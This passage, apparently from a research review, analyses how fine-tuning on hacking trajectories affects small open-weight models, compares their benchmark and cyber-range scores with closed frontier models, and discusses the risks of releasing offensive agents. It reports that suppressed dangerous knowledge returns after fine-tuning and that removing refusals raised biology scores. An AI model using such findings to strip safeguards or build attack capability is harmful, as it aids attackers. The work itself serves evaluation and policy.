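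The improvement was much smaller on other tests. Xiao and colleagues include AgencyBench in their reported average for these tests, but without it, the average over the seven other measures rose from 42.1% to 45.6%. The gain shrank to 1.3 points when the models worked without the team's command-line software.

AgencyBench may also have been unusually close to the training data. The paper illustrates its training queries with a five-part task to build the board game Gomoku, which closely matches one of the ten test tasks. If that query was among the 78, part of the gain could come from practice on the test itself. Small training sets also do not reliably help, since GLM-4.5's score fell to 29.2% after training on 260 examples from a different collection. The LIMI result therefore shows that a few examples can greatly improve a capable model on similar work, but it is weak evidence for a general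 gain in agentic skill.

A biology study provides better evidence that fine-tuning brings out existing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make open-weight models that would still lack knowledge of potentially dangerous biology after further training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They removed documents on the unwanted topics from the training data for some models, and left them in for others, which they then trained to suppress the knowledge.

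They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on general Wikipedia text unrelated to those topics. The suppressed knowledge quickly returned, but the filtered models gained none of it. Evidently, a small amount of unrelated training can uncover knowledge already in a model but can't add what is missing.

### Looking things up

An agent doesn't have to remember every fact. It can read a program's manual, search the web, or run a command and see what happens. A student model that has learned when to do these things can make up for some of the gaps in its knowledge.

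O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 biology questions based on summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models lacked the facts but answered well when given the relevant summary, which showed that they could still use those facts.

Small agents can benefit in the same way. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) compared student models that copied a teacher's written reasoning with students that copied its use of search and code. The tool-using students matched or beat reasoning-only students two to four times their size. On factual questions, they also did better than reasoning-only students given retrieved text, so part of the benefit apparently came from learning to search during the task, not just from having the text available.

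In hacking, an agent can get many of the facts from the target. It can list the running services, read the source code or try a password, and the result is correct for that machine. This helps less when the agent doesn't know what to look for.

### Biology and hacking compared

If facts are hard to add by fine-tuning, removing them from the data before training should have a lasting effect in subjects that depend on them. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by fine-tuning their filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about it, about 19 times the upper limit for CTF-Dojo's training set. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as other safeguards had.

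The test used multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, and the team acknowledges that a determined attacker could train for longer. Still, it shows that fine-tuning can be slow to teach a model missing knowledge, even when nearly every document is about that subject.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss looks different at first. The company roughly halved several collections of biology text in the model's pretraining data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that had no such reduction and did about equally well on general tests, after training both in the same way not to refuse questions. The reduction had no visible effect on the biology scores.

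The two results are compatible. Halving a collection leaves many facts in it, because a fact that appeared 1,000 times may still appear 500 times, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document. The OpenAI comparison is also less controlled. gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their biology data, while O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise identical models.

Further training improved gpt-oss more in biology than in hacking, which is surprising if facts are harder to teach. But Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to the model no longer refusing and to its use of a web browser. These changes largely gave the model access to facts it already knew or could look up, and neither made much difference in hacking.

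*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* is the most direct comparison of knowledge and skill in hacking. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on both practical exercises and multiple-choice questions about security. The first three columns show scores on the knowledge tests, and the last shows the share of Cybench tasks solved.

| Model | SecEval | Threat-intelligence questions | CyberMetric | Cybench |
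|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 72% | 73% | 89% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 73% | 87% | 28% |
| alias0 | 78% | 75% | 88% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71% | 67% | 88% | 10% |

Qwen3-32B scored about the same as GPT-5 on two of the three knowledge tests but solved roughly a third as many Cybench tasks. The alias0 model, which had the best score on two of the knowledge tests, solved fewer than half as many Cybench tasks as alias1. Knowledge scores also didn't predict success in matches where each side protected its own machine while attacking the other's. GPT-5 won 40% of these matches and alias1 won 25%, although alias1 did at least as well on every knowledge test.

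Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that knowing about security does not imply being able to attack or defend. But all four models scored within two points of one another on CyberMetric, and scores that close can't predict differences in other abilities. The questions also cover widely taught material, so the models could still differ in the rarer knowledge that a hard puzzle needs. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias0 and alias1, but that doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B.

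Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, used questions closer to the work itself. They extracted 1,996 pieces of technical knowledge from CTF writeups and made two questions from each. The model had to pick the right technique from a list in the first question, and say what to do in a given situation in the second. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, did well on the first kind and poorly on the second. Most of the techniques seem to have been in their pretraining data, but the models could not tell when to use them. Training on trajectories should be good at filling this kind of gap. However, choosing from a list is much easier than recalling a technique, so some of the models' knowledge may have been shallow.

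### Evidence on the other side

Some results suggest that knowledge limits agents more than the claim implies. Ji and colleagues built a scaffold that looked up relevant CTF techniques while the agent worked and gave it better tools. The scaffold raised the number of InterCode-CTF puzzles solved from 39 to 73 out of 100. Hints from writeups also helped CTF-Dojo's models solve more puzzles. If the models had already known everything they needed, the extra information should have mattered less.

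Neither result cleanly isolates the effect of knowledge. The scaffold changed the tools and the information together, and a writeup tells an agent which steps to take as well as which facts to use. The scaffold and the writeups also supplied information when the agent needed it, so the results are consistent with the view that looking facts up works better than training them into the model. Still, the results show that better working habits alone would have left many puzzles unsolved.

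The software-engineering agents that started out worse at CTF puzzles than ordinary models had learned to do software tasks, so their training transferred the skill but the skill did not generalise. This counts against the idea of a single agentic skill that carries over to any task. The student seems to learn a way of doing one kind of work, including its habits and formats.

The small gain that gpt-oss made from hacking exercises is harder to interpret. Its failures mostly reflected weak agentic skill, which training on trajectories should correct. If agentic skill transferred easily to any student that lacked it, gpt-oss should have improved more, unless its teacher had the same weaknesses.

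CyberForge suggests a further complication, because its largest student model became better at repair itself, not just at checking its work. That improvement could come from knowledge of particular kinds of flaw, better judgement, or both, and success rates alone don't show which.

### An experiment to separate the two

A direct test would need tasks that depend on facts the student cannot already know. Researchers could give a teacher the manual for software released after the student's pretraining ended, have the teacher attempt security exercises on that software, and train the student on the successful runs. The trained and untrained students would then attempt new exercises, with and without the manual.

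The useful measure is how much the manual adds to each student's score. Suppose the untrained student solves 10% of the exercises without the manual and 30% with it. The table shows two possible results of training.

| Student | Without the manual | With the manual | Added by the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Trained, gained only skill | 25% | 45% | 20 points |
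| Trained, gained only facts | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

A student model that gains only skill from training will still need the manual as much as before, while one that memorises the facts will no longer need it. Real results would probably fall in between. Training might also make the student better at using manuals, which would hide some of the facts it had learned. A short quiz on the manual's contents, taken without tools, would help detect that hidden knowledge.

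The researchers could also vary how often each fact appears in the training runs, for instance once, ten times or 100 times, while keeping the total number of tokens the same. If the recurrence argument is right, the student should learn the common procedure at every setting but retain only the facts that appeared often. An invented program would give tighter control, but Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts because models may learn them differently from real ones.

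Testing whether trajectories only organise existing knowledge would require a more expensive experiment. Researchers could adapt the method of *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining two models that differ only in whether their data includes text about security, then training both on the same hacking trajectories. If the trajectories mainly organise what a model already knows, the model pretrained without security text should gain much less. Both models would have to be large enough to work as agents, and the *Deep Ignorance* models had no training in following instructions or using tools.

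## How far do trained open models remain behind the frontier?

A student model can improve a great deal and still trail the best closed models by a wide margin. The "gap closed" metric combines both facts by dividing the student's gain from training by how far it originally trailed a frontier model.

### Cyber-Zero's best student and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the strongest closed model in the CTF-Dojo comparison. Zhuo and colleagues list its scores next to those of the Cyber-Zero students. The table below converts the percentages into solved tasks for the largest student, a Qwen3-32B model.

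| Test | Untrained student | Trained student | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (91 tasks) | 60 | 75 | 79 | 79% |
| NYU CTF Bench (192) | 9 | 26 | 35 | 65% |
| Cybench (40) | 2 | 7 | 12 | 50% |
| All 323 tasks | 71 | 108 | 126 | 67% |

On Cybench, for instance, the untrained student was ten tasks behind Claude. Training added five, so it closed half the gap.

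Training closed less of the gap on each harder test, so the combined figure of 67% overstates the student's progress on the harder sets. InterCode-CTF, the high-school set, accounts for 75 of the student's 108 solved tasks but only 28% of all tasks, and Claude had solved so many of that set's tasks that it had little room to pull further ahead. The student solved 86% as many tasks as Claude over all three sets, but 70% as many on the two harder sets (33 to Claude's 47).

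Cyber-Zero gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an average of 43.3% in its text, but the table in CTF-Dojo gives 39.0%. Using the higher average would reduce the share of the combined gap closed to 54%. The lower average fits the separate scores, which amount to 126 of 323 tasks, or 39.0%.

### Five extra tasks out of 40

The Cybench result is also the least certain of the three. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving each of $n$ tasks, the standard error of its score, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is

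$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model that solved seven of 40 tasks has a solve rate of 17.5%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 29%, which covers almost the whole gap between the untrained student (5%) and Claude (30%).

Even the gain from two tasks to seven could be luck. If the nine successes had been divided at random between the trained and untrained models, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 15% of the time. The evidence may be slightly stronger because both models attempted the same tasks. If the trained model solved the same two tasks as the untrained model plus five more, all five changes would still go in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time.

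Reporting the result as a share of the gap closed magnifies this noise. Claude solved only ten more tasks than the untrained student, so one more task solved by luck would have raised the figure from 50% to 60%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 40%. Averaging several attempts per task would reduce the noise. Zhuo and colleagues say they sampled three runs per task, but every Cybench score in their table corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which would rarely happen with averages over three runs.

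The gain from 71 to 108 tasks is more than three standard errors, which is strong evidence that training helped overall. It is much less certain how far behind the student remained on professional-level puzzles.

### Newer open models have passed the trained students

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is no longer a useful stand-in for the frontier. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected published Cybench scores for newer closed models. Claude Mythos Preview solved all of a 35-task subset, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.0% on a subset of the same size, and GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on 39 tasks. With the frontier score set at 100%, training closed 13% of the Cyber-Zero student's gap to the frontier on Cybench, compared with 50% when the gap is measured against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scaffolds and subsets differ, but not nearly enough to explain so large a drop.

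Open-weight models have improved almost as much. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 solved 33 of the 40 Cybench tasks in a basic scaffold without further training by Wang and colleagues, while the largest Cyber-Zero student had solved seven. On CyberGym, OpenAegis reached 58.1% after its training, while GLM-5.3 scored 85.3% in the results that Ding and Wu later audited. A trained student can therefore fall behind the next generation of ordinary open models within about a year. Training on security exercises may still be useful, since the developers of these general models may have used such exercises too.

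Progress has been slower among models that fit on one graphics card. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* compared three generations of Qwen models with 27 billion weights on ten CyberGym tasks, with three runs per task for each model. Qwen3.5 succeeded in 18 of its 30 runs, and Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 in 21 each. A compressed version of Qwen3.5 that needs only 14 GB for its weights succeeded in 19. With so few tasks, these scores are practically equal.

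### Where the two groups stand in late 2026

Cybench has become too easy to separate the best models, so harder tests are now more informative. In the published results that Wang and colleagues collected for ExploitGym, where an agent has to turn a known flaw into a working attack, open models still trail the frontier by a large margin.

| Model | Weights | ExploitGym tasks solved (of 869) |
|---|---|---|
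| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 293 (34%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 247 (28%) |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 130 (15%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 129 (15%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 61 (7%) |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 39 (4%) |

The best open-weight model in this list has caught up with GPT-5.5 but solves fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol. The GLM family has improved quickly. GLM-5.1 solved only four tasks in the original ExploitGym experiment, though it had two hours per task, compared with six in the newer runs.

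In the summer, open models still trailed the frontier on *ExploitBench*, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It gives partial credit for each step from triggering the flaw to taking control of the program. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July, scored 32% but never reached the final step of running code of its choice, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the US centre and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The strongest models reached that step on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The joint test puts GLM-5.2 at 24%, so official results for the same model and benchmark can differ by a few points.

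CAISI also has a set of 285 difficult CTF puzzles, on which GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%, Mythos Preview 65.6% and GLM-5.2 39.3%. The puzzles come from Arizona State University's teaching platform, which also supplied CTF-Dojo. The test would therefore be fair for a student model trained on CTF-Dojo only if any shared puzzles were removed first.

The institutes' most realistic tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. AISI's "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a planted 32-step attack route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, Kimi K3 averaged 17, and the best US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs.

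By December, the leading open-weight model had gone well beyond this. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three newer ranges with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range, which some other closed models have completed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on a range with no deliberately planted route, where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

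The institutes tested these open models as their developers released them, without further training by outsiders. No comparable range results exist for the Cyber-Zero, CTF-Dojo or CyberFactory student models.

### Counting the lag in months

Score differences are hard to interpret when the tests keep changing, so the institutes often give the lag in months. They find the earliest closed model that performed about as well as a given open-weight model and count the months between their releases.

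In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. CAISI independently found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

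Barry made a similar estimate for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. AISI's December results suggest that the lag has stayed roughly the same since July.

| Source | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 tests | Leading models of the time | 6 to 10 months |
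| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 months, or 5 until the weights came out |

The last row is just the time from the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and of its weights in November. Together, the estimates support a lag of about half a year or slightly less. They are weaker evidence that the lag is still shrinking.

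The lag depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's separate tasks. On "The Last Ones", it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model for hacking at the time, so its lag there was longer than the four to seven months in AISI's headline. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the same model was about eight months behind on CAISI's measure of overall ability, which covers much more than hacking.

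AISI considers its ranges weaker evidence than its separate tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls in a range lacks the security skill for the next step or the general ability to keep a long plan going. That distinction matters because training on trajectories seems better suited to correcting poor working habits than to supplying missing knowledge.

CAISI combines its test results using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On its scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 50% chance of solving a task would rise to about 91%. The method can compare models that attempted different tasks, but its estimates are less certain when there is little data. CAISI's estimate for Kimi K3 uses only ExploitBench results,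 so it has a wider margin of error than the others.

An open model can also be only a few months behind the frontier and still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on CAISI's measure, yet Mythos Preview, which had appeared two months before it, scored more than two and a half times as high on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in ability AISI had seen, and in July no open-weight model had reached their level. AISI warned then that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that at least one has, but the GPT-6 models have moved the frontier again with their results on Zero Energy.

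The early students fit the same pattern. Cyber-Zero's largest student appeared in August 2025 and scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so it was more than seven months behind. That lag is at least as long as the shortest ones AISI measured among leading open models that year. OpenAI found that, as of August 2025, its trained gpt-oss was only three points behind o3 on professional CTF puzzles.

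### What changes a score besides the model

The same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* is a scaffold that divides an attack into stages and has several copies of a model try different approaches at once. The copies get expert advice for each stage and share a record of what has worked. With eight hours per task, GLM-5.2 solved 82.5% of Cybench in a basic scaffold, 87.5% in the coding scaffold OpenCode and 97.5% in DoGNAVY-Exploit. It solved the one remaining task when it had ten hours.

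The best and worst of these scaffolds differ by 15 points, about the same as the gap between GLM-5.2 in the basic scaffold and the best closed models. But Wang and colleagues ran only GLM models in the new scaffold, so we can't conclude that GLM-5.2 has caught up. Closed models might gain from it too, at least on tests where they still have room to improve.

On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 157 tasks in the new DoGNAVY-Exploit scaffold, compared with 130 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Wang and colleagues ran the new scaffold on only 485 tasks, which their own experts had selected, so its 32% success rate is not comparable with rates on the full set. The number of solved tasks is a fairer comparison, since running the remaining tasks could only have raised it, but the new scaffold had eight hours per task and the published Claude Code runs had six.

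Time limits favour fast models and fast hardware. CyberGym's usual limit is one hour, but *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* doubled it because one hour cut off the slowest models more often, which would have distorted the comparison between model sizes. A token limit avoids this problem. AISI gave each model five attempts per task with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then repeated the comparison on a larger set of tasks with 50 million tokens per task. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models, so that result doesn't seem to depend on the token limit.

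However, comparisons at equal token limits don't account for price. At the prices AISI used, 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could make one attempt with Opus or about 70 with DeepSeek. Those 70 attempts are worth less than 70 independent ones because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and more attempts don't help with a step the model can never complete. But for tasks that both models can complete, the cheaper one may be the better choice. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

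The institutes also tried to measure what models can do at their best, so CAISI ran the US closed models with their system-level safeguards turned off. The public versions may refuse or block the same work, so for people without special access, the practical gap between closed and open-weight models may be smaller than in the tests. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. It did not test whether further training on hacking runs would shorten their lag.

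### The dispute over offensive agents

AISI sees the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A developer that serves a closed model can monitor its use, improve its filters, ban users or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses these options, and users can remove any remaining safeguards. AISI therefore calls the risk from releasing highly capable hacking models irreversible, though it acknowledges that open weights allow private use, adaptation and some kinds of safety research.

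Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that defenders need to use agents to attack their own systems first and learn which weaknesses are likely to matter, because safeguards on closed models do not stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model. Skilled attackers have been scarce, so most attackers have either concentrated on valuable targets or used the same crude tools on everyone. With an agent, an attacker can tailor attacks to thousands of neglected systems and, because each attempt is cheap, make money even if most attempts fail.

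Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue for building offensive agents, but not for releasing them to everyone. They want organisations to test each version, limit where it can run based on its capabilities, and confine it to isolated, audited cyber ranges. Records of its attacks would help train separate agents that can only detect and repair flaws, and organisations could safely release those.

The CTF-Dojo paper, which has the same lead author, is more favourable to openness. In the ethics statement, the team acknowledges that the work makes it easier to train powerful hacking agents, but argues that these abilities will become widely available anyway and that open research with safeguards will help defenders. The team also promised to release its code and data-processing pipeline.

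Both positions have a weakness. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues point out that models behind access controls can leak or be copied, but so can the agents they want to confine. They also concede that it would be hard to keep expert-level agents in the hands of responsible researchers. The argument that wide access is inevitable does little to establish when it will come, and a six-month delay could be valuable if defenders used it well.

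The main disagreement in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* is whether defenders can use open models well. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different organisations, since a technology company with its own security engineers can start using a new open model within days, while a hospital may wait months for a supplier to fix its software.

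How much harm one more release would do also depends on what available models can already do. A student that solves seven Cybench tasks adds little to what an attacker can already do with GLM-5.2. Practice environments with automatic checks may matter more than the students trained in them, because newer, stronger models can be trained in the same environments. Recorded runs probably lose their value sooner, since a model already better than the teacher has less to learn from them.

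One compromise is to try to make a model worse at hacking before releasing its weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI reduced the model's hacking-related training data before releasing the weights. The model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges. Nobody outside the company can tell how much difference the reduction made, because they have no version trained on the full data for comparison. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues would expect the effect to be limited, because they think hacking ability comes mostly from general reasoning and programming skill, which a developer can't remove without making the model less useful.
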